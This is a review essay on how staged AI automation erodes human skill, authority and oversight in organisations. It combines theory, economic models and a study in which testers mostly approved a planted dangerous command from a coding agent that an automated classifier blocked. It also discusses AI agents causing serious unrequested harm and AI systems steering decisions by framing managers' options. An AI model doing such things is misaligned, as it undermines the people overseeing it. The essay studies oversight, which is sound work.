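# Human Control in Organisations That Automate Work with AI in Stages

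## What staged automation, inspection and human agency mean

Staged automation means handing a task to a computer system in steps. The system first suggests what to do, then acts once a person has approved, then acts while a person supervises, and finally acts alone. Organisations increasingly do this with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several actions with software tools rather than only answer questions. Each step can look small, and a person is usually still formally in charge, but that person may no longer control the work. A common safeguard is to let people see the system's plans, rules and records. This might protect their control, or it might only make them more comfortable with giving it up.

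### An invoice team in five steps

In an invented company, a team of clerks handles about 4,000 supplier invoices a month. A clerk compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, decides whether to pay, and sends the money. The finance manager wrote the rules, one of which is that the three documents must agree to within 2 per cent. Over three years the company brings in an AI system.

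| Step | Who sets the rules | Who decides | Who could notice an error | Who could still do the job by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI reads invoices and fills in a form | The manager | The clerk | The clerk, with invoice and form side by side | Every clerk |
| 2. The AI recommends "pay" or "hold" | The manager, plus patterns the AI drew from past payments | The clerk | The clerk, on opening the documents behind the recommendation | Every clerk, with less practice |
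| 3. The AI pays after approval | The manager, past patterns and the vendor's default settings | The clerk on paper; the AI wherever the clerk approves unread | The clerk, in the moments before the click | Clerks who joined before step 2 |
| 4. The AI pays while a person watches | All of these, plus exceptions the AI stored from clerks' corrections | The AI, unless a clerk steps in | The clerk on watch, within the hour before the money leaves | The same clerks, now rusty |
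| 5. The AI pays alone, with later audits | Whoever last edited the settings | The AI | An auditor, weeks later | Perhaps nobody |

Suppose a criminal writes in a supplier's name, announces a new bank account and sends a convincing invoice. At step 1 a clerk may remember that this supplier has used the same bank for ten years, and phone to check. At step 2 the amounts agree, so the form shows a recommendation to pay, and the clerk has to disagree with it to catch the fraud. At step 3 the clerk gets a permission prompt, a message that asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. A single clerk who spends half a minute on each of 200 invoices a day spends an hour and forty minutes approving them, with no time to phone about any of them. At step 4 the payment goes out unless the clerk on watch objects within the hour, and this clerk sees mostly unusual cases, since automation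 tends to leave people the hardest tasks. At step 5, long after the money has gone, an auditor checks 50 of the quarter's roughly 12,000 payments, so the chance that the sample includes this one is 1 in 240.

The company in this story could avoid this outcome by having the system hold every invoice with a changed bank account, or by keeping its clerks in practice. Evidence from real organisations is needed to establish whether they drift as this one does.

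### Why "how automated is it?" has no single answer

Steps in automation are usually described as levels on a scale. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, lists ten levels derived from work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level one, the system offers no help. At level two it offers all the options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it acts if the user approves, and at level six it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven it acts and then informs the user, at level eight it informs the user only on request, and at level nine it does so only if it finds that necessary. At level ten it acts with no human involvement.

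Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the invoice story fit the fourth, fifth and sixth rungs well. Step 5 belongs near the top, depending on what the system reports. Step 1 doesn't fit any rung, because the AI does all of the reading but doesn't help with the decision.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, addresses this problem by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and letting each have its own level of automation. For the invoice team at step 1, gathering is highly automated and the other three functions are not automated. A rival firm might have clerks type in and decide on every invoice, then let the bank's software pay on the due date with nobody involved. There, carrying out the action is highly automated but gathering is manual. Both might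 call themselves partly automated, but they risk different errors. In the rival firm, nobody can stop a payment once the clerk has decided. The invoice team's clerk has full power over the decision but relies on what the AI has gathered, so if the AI misreads one digit of an account number, even a careful decision sends the money to a stranger.

The level of automation can also differ from one invoice to the next. The FAA recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. Following that advice, an organisation could handle the monthly electricity bill at step 5 but keep any invoice with a new bank account at step 2.

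Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, divide company work slightly differently, into a trigger, a decision, an execution and optional controls on the last two. The trigger is a useful addition because at step 5 the AI also determines which messages count as invoices. If it files a genuine invoice as advertising, an audit of payments will not reveal the mistake, because no payment was made.

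Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The invoice team could therefore use the same AI model at step 2 or step 5. Somebody in the company has to choose the step, and a better system does not by itself move the team up.

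### What people can inspect

Inspectable coordination is an arrangement in which the people involved can read and change the plans, rules, task status and past actions of an AI system that organises work. Each of these helps with different errors. The plan shows what the system will do next, such as tomorrow's 180 invoice payments, and a clerk who reads it can stop a bad one before the money leaves. The rules are standing instructions, so a mistake in one affects every invoice it applies to, and a single correction can prevent many bad payments. The task status shows which invoices are waiting and for whom, so a clerk can find one that has sat for six weeks. The record of past actions comes too late to stop a bad payment, but an auditor needs it to work out what happened.

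*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to organise a university seminar by email. The agent proposes a plan, and the organiser approves it. A panel beside the plan lists policies written in ordinary language and highlights the one the agent is applying. A dashboard shows each speaker's date, and a log keeps every message. In one example, a professor asks to speak by video, which no policy covers. The agent stops and asks the organiser, who types that video is allowed, and the system stores the answer as a new rule. This is convenient, but it means that a reply typed in five seconds to settle one case governs later ones. In the invoice team, a reply such as "yes, pay this one without the delivery note" could become a rule for later invoices.

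Rules and records also go out of date. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) argues that written traces of work persist while the activity around them and their meaning to people change. For example, a supplier may still be marked "verified" two years after the clerk who verified it has left. Teams therefore need ways to understand and change the status of these traces, as well as store them.

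Calling a system inspectable means only that people are able to look at how it works. They may not open the log, even if everyone has access to it. They may open it and not understand an entry such as "rule 14, confidence 0.93". Or they may understand that rule 14 is wrong but be unable to fix it because only the vendor can edit it. Access rights show who is able to look, and click records show who did. Understanding has to be tested, for example by asking a clerk to predict what the system will do with the next ten invoices. A list of who holds editing rights and how fast an edit takes effect shows who has the power to change the system.

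The upper levels that Feng and colleagues describe are designed to let users inspect more than they can change. The agent shows an approver its plan for transparency but does not ask for comments on it. An observer can still read the activity logs, but the only control is an emergency off-switch. With only that switch, the invoice team would have to stop all 200 of the day's payments to stop one.

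### The parts of human agency and how to measure them

Human agency at work is people's power to set the goals of their work, make its decisions, notice and stop errors, and do the work without the system if they must. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, instead uses "agency" only for starting actions intentionally and for the experience of directing the outcome, and "control" for the concrete means of doing so. A questionnaire can usefully capture that experience, but the four powers need separate measures because a clerk at step 3 can feel in charge while approving everything unread.

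To assess human control over goals, a researcher can examine the history of the rules, including who proposed each change, who could have refused it, and how many current rules began as a vendor's default or a stored exception. Control over decisions is harder to assess. The clerk at step 3 has formal authority, which is the right to decide, but may lack real authority, which is effective control over what happens and depends on who has the information. An approval rate of 99.5 per cent does not show whether the clerk has real authority, because it could come from a clerk who approves recommendations without checking them or from an attentive clerk with a very good system. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to know the right answers and, ideally, have the clerk commit to a choice before seeing the recommendation.

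Noticing errors is the easiest power to test. The company plants false invoices, counts how many the team catches and times how long each one takes to stop. To find out who could do the work alone, it switches the system off for a day and compares speed and accuracy with the team's results from before step 1. The FAA says that taking back manual control should not depend on skills that the automation may have degraded, which is a demanding standard. A poor result that day could come from deskilling, the loss of a skill that people once had, or from failure to acquire the skill at all. For example, a clerk who joined at step 4 never learned to match an invoice to an order, because the system did the work on which earlier clerks learned. Practice may bring back a veteran's skill, but the newcomer needs teaching from the beginning by someone who still knows how. Marx and colleagues call the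 company's version of this loss "uninvention": the company loses skill and knowledge of the field because it automated a process that it had not fully understood or written down.

Single scales of agency miss much of this. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations with the Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues (2025), which has five steps from "AI handles alone" to "complete human involvement". The scale makes very large comparisons possible, but its wording mostly concerns how much human input the AI needs to finish the task. An agent that cannot proceed without constant clicks would rank high, whether or not anyone read what they were approving. A conversation also cannot show whether the person could have done the task without the AI. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) use broader criteria. They count AI as augmenting work only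 under six conditions, which cover people's long-term learning, career pathways and job purpose as well as accountability, recovery from errors and meaningful human control.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people thought it was not enough to require a human somewhere in the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted both conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

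Tracking is the condition that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the software. The condition partly concerns how the system would have behaved if the circumstances had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without fail, but was found to be detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an invoice system could pay correctly for two years because honest suppliers happen to use familiar templates, and then pay the first criminal who copies one. A clean payment record doesn't rule this out. The company has to find out whether the system would have held the payment if the account had belonged to someone else, and planted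 cases are one way to do so.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails in an army. The programmers know the machine's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the machine. The invoice team can fail in the same way. The vendor's engineer knows that the system does not check changes of bank account but assumes that the clerks do, while the finance manager, who answers for every payment, assumes that the system checks them.

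On this account, control does not require a person to approve each act. Step 5 could pass if the system holds the right cases and a manager who understands its limits answers for it, while Step 3 could fail even if a person clicks to approve every payment. The theory also covers inspection. It gives users a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

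Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that a company cannot satisfy tracing just by naming somebody, though it might be tempted to meet a legal duty of oversight that way. The person needs training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act. Kozlovski also raises a difficulty for tracking, which is that reasons do not always determine one right action. For example, a small supplier in trouble might ask for early payment in a month when the company is short of cash. If neither choice is clearly better, the system has no correct answer to track, yet it will still do one or the other 4,000 times a month. It seems better to treat such cases as choices of goals, which the manager should make.

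Meaningful human control is also narrower than human agency. A system can meet both conditions while being used for bad ends, such as deliberately paying small suppliers late. It can also meet them when no clerk is left who could pay an invoice by hand. But it may stop meeting them if the manager understood the system's limits from years of doing the job and the next manager has never done it.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

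Most of what matters in the invoice story takes years. An afternoon's experiment can test whether a clerk catches a planted fraud that afternoon, but not whether the same clerk would catch it after eighteen months of correct recommendations, or anything about a clerk who hasn't joined yet.

Most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place within single sessions and measures accuracy and reliance straight afterwards, according to De Jong (2026) in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found only 11 that observed more than one episode. They chose the works to cover a range of mechanisms, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, but a search for studies of how people and AI adapt to each other ought to favour longer ones. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026),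 in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, divide work with AI into four stages and place deskilling in the last, adoption, where it follows from extended use of automation that a single session can't capture. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a set of experiments with 1,222 participants, found these effects after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help but leaves open whether they grow or fade with daily use.

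Longer studies alone would not settle whether independent judgement survives repeated use. De Jong points out that the studies that follow people over repeated use mostly track trust and reliance, and do not test this. A study long enough to detect a decline in skill also loses the clean comparison that makes an experiment convincing. Over three years the company changes its software, suppliers and staff, and there is seldom a closely matched company that stayed at step 1. If the team is worse at checking invoices at the end, its members may have lost the skill, or the two best clerks may have left.

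## Theories of how automation changes skill and authority

Few studies follow a workplace for years, so most expectations about staged automation rest on theory. Psychologists, sociologists, management scholars and economists have explained how people might lose skill or authority as a system takes over their work. They disagree about what causes the loss, and so about what could stop it.

### Bainbridge on the operator who must take over

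Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a person watches automatic controls and takes over when they fail. The argument has three premises:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. Skill and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
3. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

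It follows that automation takes away the practice that the remaining job requires.

An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like the beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people use it less often. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later operators would never have.

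Even motivated people can't usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

If people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if more efficient methods exist. A very clear display may also have a drawback, because people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would therefore learn less about a plant from a display that required little thought. If this speculation is right, a good dashboard could help a clerk now but leave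 them less able to work without it.

Some of the evidence in the paper counts against its argument. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it freed them to think. The argument also depends on how urgent the task is. Bainbridge granted that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A clerk with a day to look into a held payment needs less fluency than a pilot with ten seconds to act, though the clerk still has to recognise that something is odd.

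Bainbridge expected people who had only monitored a system for years to be worse at catching its failures and taking over than colleagues who had kept working by hand, unless they received extra training. Evidence that they did equally well without it would count against the theory. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise.

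### Braverman on the separation of planning from doing

Bainbridge treats the loss of skill as an unintended result of design. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that it serves employers, who want as much work as they can get for the wages they pay. Workers who alone know how to do a job can influence its pace and pay. Managers therefore collect that knowledge, do the planning themselves or build it into machines, and leave workers with simple steps that lower-paid people can carry out. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution and linked it to the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor. *Defending Marx and Braverman* points out that he thought this was happening to office workers as well as manual workers, and that he disputed the view that workforces were becoming more skilled.

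In the invoice team, a clerk who knows which suppliers tend to bill twice has knowledge that the company needs. Once the clerk types it into the system as a rule, the company keeps it even if the clerk leaves. A readable rulebook lets clerks correct the system, but it also makes them easier to replace.

One reply is that automation often takes the dull part of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on the value of the remaining work depends on whether it removes the job's expert or inexpert tasks. A clerk's job demands more expertise if AI types the forms and the clerk investigates suspicious suppliers, but less if AI judges the suppliers and the clerk corrects its typing.

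Burawoy, in *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, objects that Braverman treats workers' resistance as mere friction. Braverman's theory holds only if employers believe that separating planning from doing is in their interest, can impose it, and are right that it benefits them. Burawoy finds historical exceptions to all three conditions. Managers are also divided, because departments and levels compete with one another. He contrasts the United States, where machines came before large-scale unions, with Britain, where workers had already organised when the machines arrived. He wrote that British shop-floor workers still had more control over their work than American workers.

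Effects also vary between workplaces. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mines. A new mining method disrupted the miners' social organisation, with results that neither an engineering nor a social analysis could have predicted alone. A defender of Braverman can accept much of this. *Comments by Donald Swartz* reads Braverman as attributing the separation of planning work from carrying it out to Taylor's methods of management, and Burawoy as attributing it to the division of labour and new technology. If Braverman was right, two firms could buy the same AI and only one would deskill its clerks.

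A fair test would compare many firms that adopt the same system. If clerks gained a say over the rules and took on harder work even where managers could easily have prevented it, Braverman's account would be wrong. If that happened only where workers were well organised, Burawoy's version would be better supported.

### How assistance turns into automation

Managers in Braverman's account intend to take over the planning, but Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, describe how a firm could end up automating a task that it first meant only to help people do. They start from three popular business books that advise companies to prefer augmentation, in which people and machines work closely together, to automation, in which the machine takes over. They accept that a firm can choose between the two for one task at one moment, but argue that over time each can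 lead to the other.

A firm can automate a simple routine task, such as completing invoices, at once by writing down the rules. For a complex task, nobody knows all the rules, so experts have to work with the system. They supply examples, check what it has learned, throw out spurious patterns and try again. Each round moves some of the experts' unwritten knowledge into the model. Once the model is good enough, the firm can take the experts out of the task. At JPMorgan Chase, experienced HR managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job applicants' performance and remove biased ones, and the bank then automated the assessment.

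On this account, overseeing a system can also train it. When the invoice clerks correct the AI at step 4, their corrections provide the training data that makes step 5 possible. Raisch and Krakowski warn that too much emphasis on either automation or augmentation sets off self-reinforcing cycles that harm firms and society. Researchers have since traced such feedback loops in an accounting firm.

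The theory rules out very little. It fits both firms that move from assistance to automation and firms that move back. Raisch and Krakowski say only that collaboration "sometimes" produces a model good enough to automate the task, and a few chosen companies can't show how often this happens. A sharper, testable version would predict that tasks on which people teach the system become fully automated more often than similar tasks on which they don't. That version would be wrong if people kept sharing those tasks with the systems for many years while the systems improved.

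### Formal and real authority

A manager can lose control even if the company removes no one from the task. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens between a boss, the "principal", and a subordinate, the "agent". Both can study a set of possible projects. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. More effort raises these probabilities, but effort is burdensome. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make that better than doing nothing, and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

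If the agent is an AI system, it effectively decides whenever it is informed and the manager is not. This happens in (1 − E)e of cases, where E is the probability that the manager is informed, e is the probability that the system is, and the two are independent. When e = 0.9, a manager who is informed 60 per cent of the time leaves 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the decisions to the system. If the manager gets busier and E falls to 0.1, the system's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though no formal right has changed and the manager may still overrule any decision.

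The model also explains why E might fall without any extra workload. The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where B is the value of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. She keeps checking until the cost of a little more checking equals the benefit, which is (1 − αe)B. A better-informed system has a higher e and a better-aligned one has a higher α. Both reduce the benefit of checking, so a rational manager checks less.

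To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, let α = 0.9 and let the cost of checking be BE²/2, so the manager's best choice is E = 1 − 0.9e. When e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, E falls from 0.55 to 0.19, and the system's share of decisions rises from 0.23 to 0.73. If the manager had kept checking as before, the share would have reached only about 0.4. Complacency can therefore be a sensible response to a good system, at least for the person doing the checking.

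In this model, readable plans and records lower the cost of checking. Halving that cost in the example doubles E from 0.19 to 0.38 and cuts the system's share from 0.73 to 0.56. People regain some control through inspection, but they can lose it again if the system improves further.

Urgency also shifts real authority to the subordinate, because a principal who is short of time approves without looking if their interests overlap enough. Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement close to step 4 of the invoice story, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop the work later at a cost. She intervenes only if she discovers that the loss is large. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI and adds that a system can acquire real authority by selecting the options that managers see and framing the trade-offs between them. A firm may not want to resist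 this shift. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that firms may rationally give workers too little authority over decisions, even where AI could assist those workers.

Software differs from the human subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model in two ways. Those subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them, so the boss gains something by giving up control, and Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does better when its bosses are somewhat overloaded. Being overruled doesn't reduce an AI system's effort, so a company with overloaded managers loses control without gaining any effort in return. The second, more serious difference is that an uninformed agent in the model admits its ignorance and recommends doing nothing, whereas an AI system may make a confident recommendation based on poor information. Approving such a recommendation unread is much riskier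 than the model implies.

How often managers overrule the system is a poor test of the theory. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to reject, and a system that learns from past approvals could do the same. A better test is to compare outcomes with the choices managers committed to before seeing the system's proposal. If outcomes kept following those choices when the system proposed something else, even as it improved and the workload grew, real authority would not have moved.

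### A simple model of skill

Checking takes skill, so E may also fall because managers forget how to judge the work. The model below is an illustration and not an estimate. Let S be a worker's skill, from 0 to 1, and let a be the share of the work that the system does. Practice by hand closes the gap to full skill at rate g, and existing skill decays at rate d on the automated work:

monthly change in S = g(1 − a)(1 − S) − daS

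Skill settles where the gain equals the loss, at

S = g(1 − a) / [g(1 − a) + da].

| Long-run skill when the automated share is | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning faster than forgetting (g = 0.2, d = 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Equal rates (g = d) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Forgetting faster than learning (g = 0.05, d = 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

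In the first row, skill falls by a fifth when half of the work is automated, and by about half of its original level when the next 40 per cent is automated. The fall is steepest late because the model assumes that people learn four times as fast as they forget, so reduced practice maintains most of their skill until hardly any practice is left. With equal rates the decline is a straight line, and if people forget faster than they learn, most of the loss comes early. The model also assumes that every hour of work by hand teaches the same amount and that watching teaches nothing. If the system takes the easy cases and leaves the instructive ones, skill should decline less than the table shows.

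The loss is also slow. If the automated share of work jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 for a worker with a skill of 0.80, skill falls by only 0.03 in the first month and takes almost eleven months to fall halfway to its new level. A study that lasted a few weeks could easily miss this decline. Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and in this model a small amount of practice has a large effect on skill. Cutting the automated share from 0.9 to 0.8 raises long-run skill from 0.31 to 0.50.

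The model would be wrong if measurements at several levels of automation showed that people who did a tenth of the work by hand stayed as skilled as people who did half. It would also be wrong if veterans regained a lost skill much faster than beginners learned it, because the model treats everyone with the same skill level S alike.

### Who trains the next generation

Beginners need practice, but firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills because a rival can hire the trained worker away, a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that juniors usually cover this cost by earning money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, juniors lose this way of paying for their training.

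Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. AI raises the floor, the level juniors must exceed to be worth employing. It can also raise the ceiling, what a fully trained person produces with AI's help. Training remains at least as profitable as before AI if the ceiling is more than *e* (Euler's number, about 2.72) times the floor. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may stop. Garicano and Rayo measure the floor by what AI produces alone in one version of the paper, and by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI in a newer one.

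A simplified version shows where the number comes from. Suppose a junior earns no wage, currently produces x a year, and could leave at any time to earn x a year for good. A fully trained worker earns y a year. With an interest rate of r, the junior stays only while x is no more than y × exp(−r × years of training left). The senior therefore teaches as much as possible without making it worthwhile for the junior to leave. If training lasts T years, the junior's work is worth yT × exp(−rT) to the senior. This is highest when T = 1/r, which means the junior starts at y/2.72. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, training then takes ten years. If AI can already do what such a beginner does, the junior has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn from the senior. If the junior has to start at y/1.5, training takes about four years and, for the same y, the senior's profit is 27 per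 cent lower.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can reduce what the next generation learns even if every junior keeps a job. In this model, novices learn by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. Suppose ten top partners have four juniors each. If automation lets each partner manage with two, the other twenty juniors go to less able partners. Output rises at once because machines do the routine work better and more partners are active. But half of the juniors now learn from weaker mentors and will become weaker mentors themselves. The juniors might be willing to pay to stay with the best partners, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future skill, and can't accept a wage below zero.

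The same model also includes an opposing effect, in which automation can save the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more juniors in total. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though nobody has yet tracked where the affected juniors went.

Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, lists evidence for and against the view that AI helps inexperienced workers. Payroll and vacancy data show sharp declines since 2022 in entry-level jobs exposed to AI. Yet in several studies, including one of 5,179 customer support agents, AI assistance helped the least experienced workers most. A theoretical model by Ide and Talamàs may reconcile these findings. In it, AI that can't act alone mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. The same tool could therefore help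 a junior clerk at step 2 of the invoice story and displace that clerk at step 5. Even at step 2, producing more with AI does not show that the clerk is learning.

Apprenticeship might also survive in another form, with juniors learning by correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career in which a worker starts as a voice agent, becomes an escalation specialist, then evaluates quality and later designs AI conversations. It is unclear whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that universities could bring graduates above the floor before they start work.

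Garicano and Rayo's model would be wrong if firms with a ratio well below 2.72 kept training juniors for as long as before, without subsidies. To test Ide's model, researchers would have to record whom juniors work for as well as how many have jobs. If the best mentors kept as many juniors as before, the loss Ide predicts would not follow.

### New tasks and competitive pressure

Automation also creates work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that machines displace people from old tasks while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. In their account, demand for labour recovers if the new tasks arrive fast enough. In the invoice team, clerks might start testing the system's rules or investigating fraud. In Ide's model, new tasks that need a lot of labour also lead the best experts to hire more novices and so pass on more of their knowledge.

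However, the new tasks may not go to people, since a system that can learn most office work could take them as soon as they appear. Demand for labour also doesn't ensure that people have control, because a firm could employ many people to click through permission prompts. It would count against the argument if, over a long period, AI took over old tasks and then did most of the new ones from the start.

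Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states broadly serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. The researchers expect competition to drive the replacement, because a company that insists on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage against one that hands decisions to AI. Firms and workers who see this coming invest less in human skills, which makes the next handover easier to justify. People could lose their influence this way without anyone deciding that they should, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

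Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to keep the economy in check, because institutions can as easily corrupt as correct each other. Using one to fix another may only move the problem. For example, a state that taxes AI to support its citizens no longer depends on taxing their work, so it has less reason to listen to them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer to AI in ways that distort their judgement, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

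Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so it is implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Burawoy made much the same criticism of Braverman. This objection is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. But opposition can fail, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and protests to lose force as institutions need people less.

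Kulveit and colleagues' premise that competition favours firms that drop human oversight is the easiest part of their argument to check inside organisations. Oversight costs money, but missing one large fraud could cost the invoice team more than a year of a clerk's checking time, so competition might favour the firm that checks. The premise would fail if firms with strict human oversight grew as fast as rivals that had dropped it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. If both levelled off in competitive industries while AI kept improving, their argument would be much weaker.

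## Experiments on whether people catch errors they could inspect

The economic models predict that people have less reason to check a system as it improves, so it matters how much they still check. An experimenter can measure this by planting a harmful action among ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse it.

### One dangerous command

The largest such experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command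 did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an AI classifier that reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in short and long sessions.

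The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the check alone, so the testers added almost nothing. They might add more if they saw only the few commands that the check flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, and software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe becoming less careful and clicking through familiar prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the command near the start. The fall may also partly reflect a change in who was answering. If testers who read every command got through fewer prompts, fast clickers would make up a larger share of those who answered more than 50.

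### How far to trust the result

With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way, but the study's design could move it much further.

The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing real was at stake. Programmers who know a project can more easily see that a command doesn't belong in it, and they have more reason to care. A person in a test environment may also sensibly approve something that would be reckless to approve at work. Both conditions probably made refusals rarer than they would be in real projects. The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic describes them as professional testers, but they are called "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If some of them couldn't read the commands well, experienced programmers would catch more than these testers did.

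Other features of the experiment have the opposite effect, making people more likely to catch the error than they would be at work. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command at work may look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. One was a request to run a Python set-up script, which looks like an ordinary installation step but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still approve something destructive.

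The most serious objection to these experiments is their lack of stakes, but higher stakes may not make people read more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, of whom 65 worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, those 65 reported approving without close review more often than the others did. This doesn't show that danger makes people careless, and people may misreport their own habits. Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The stakes in these sessions were real, but the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the sessions.

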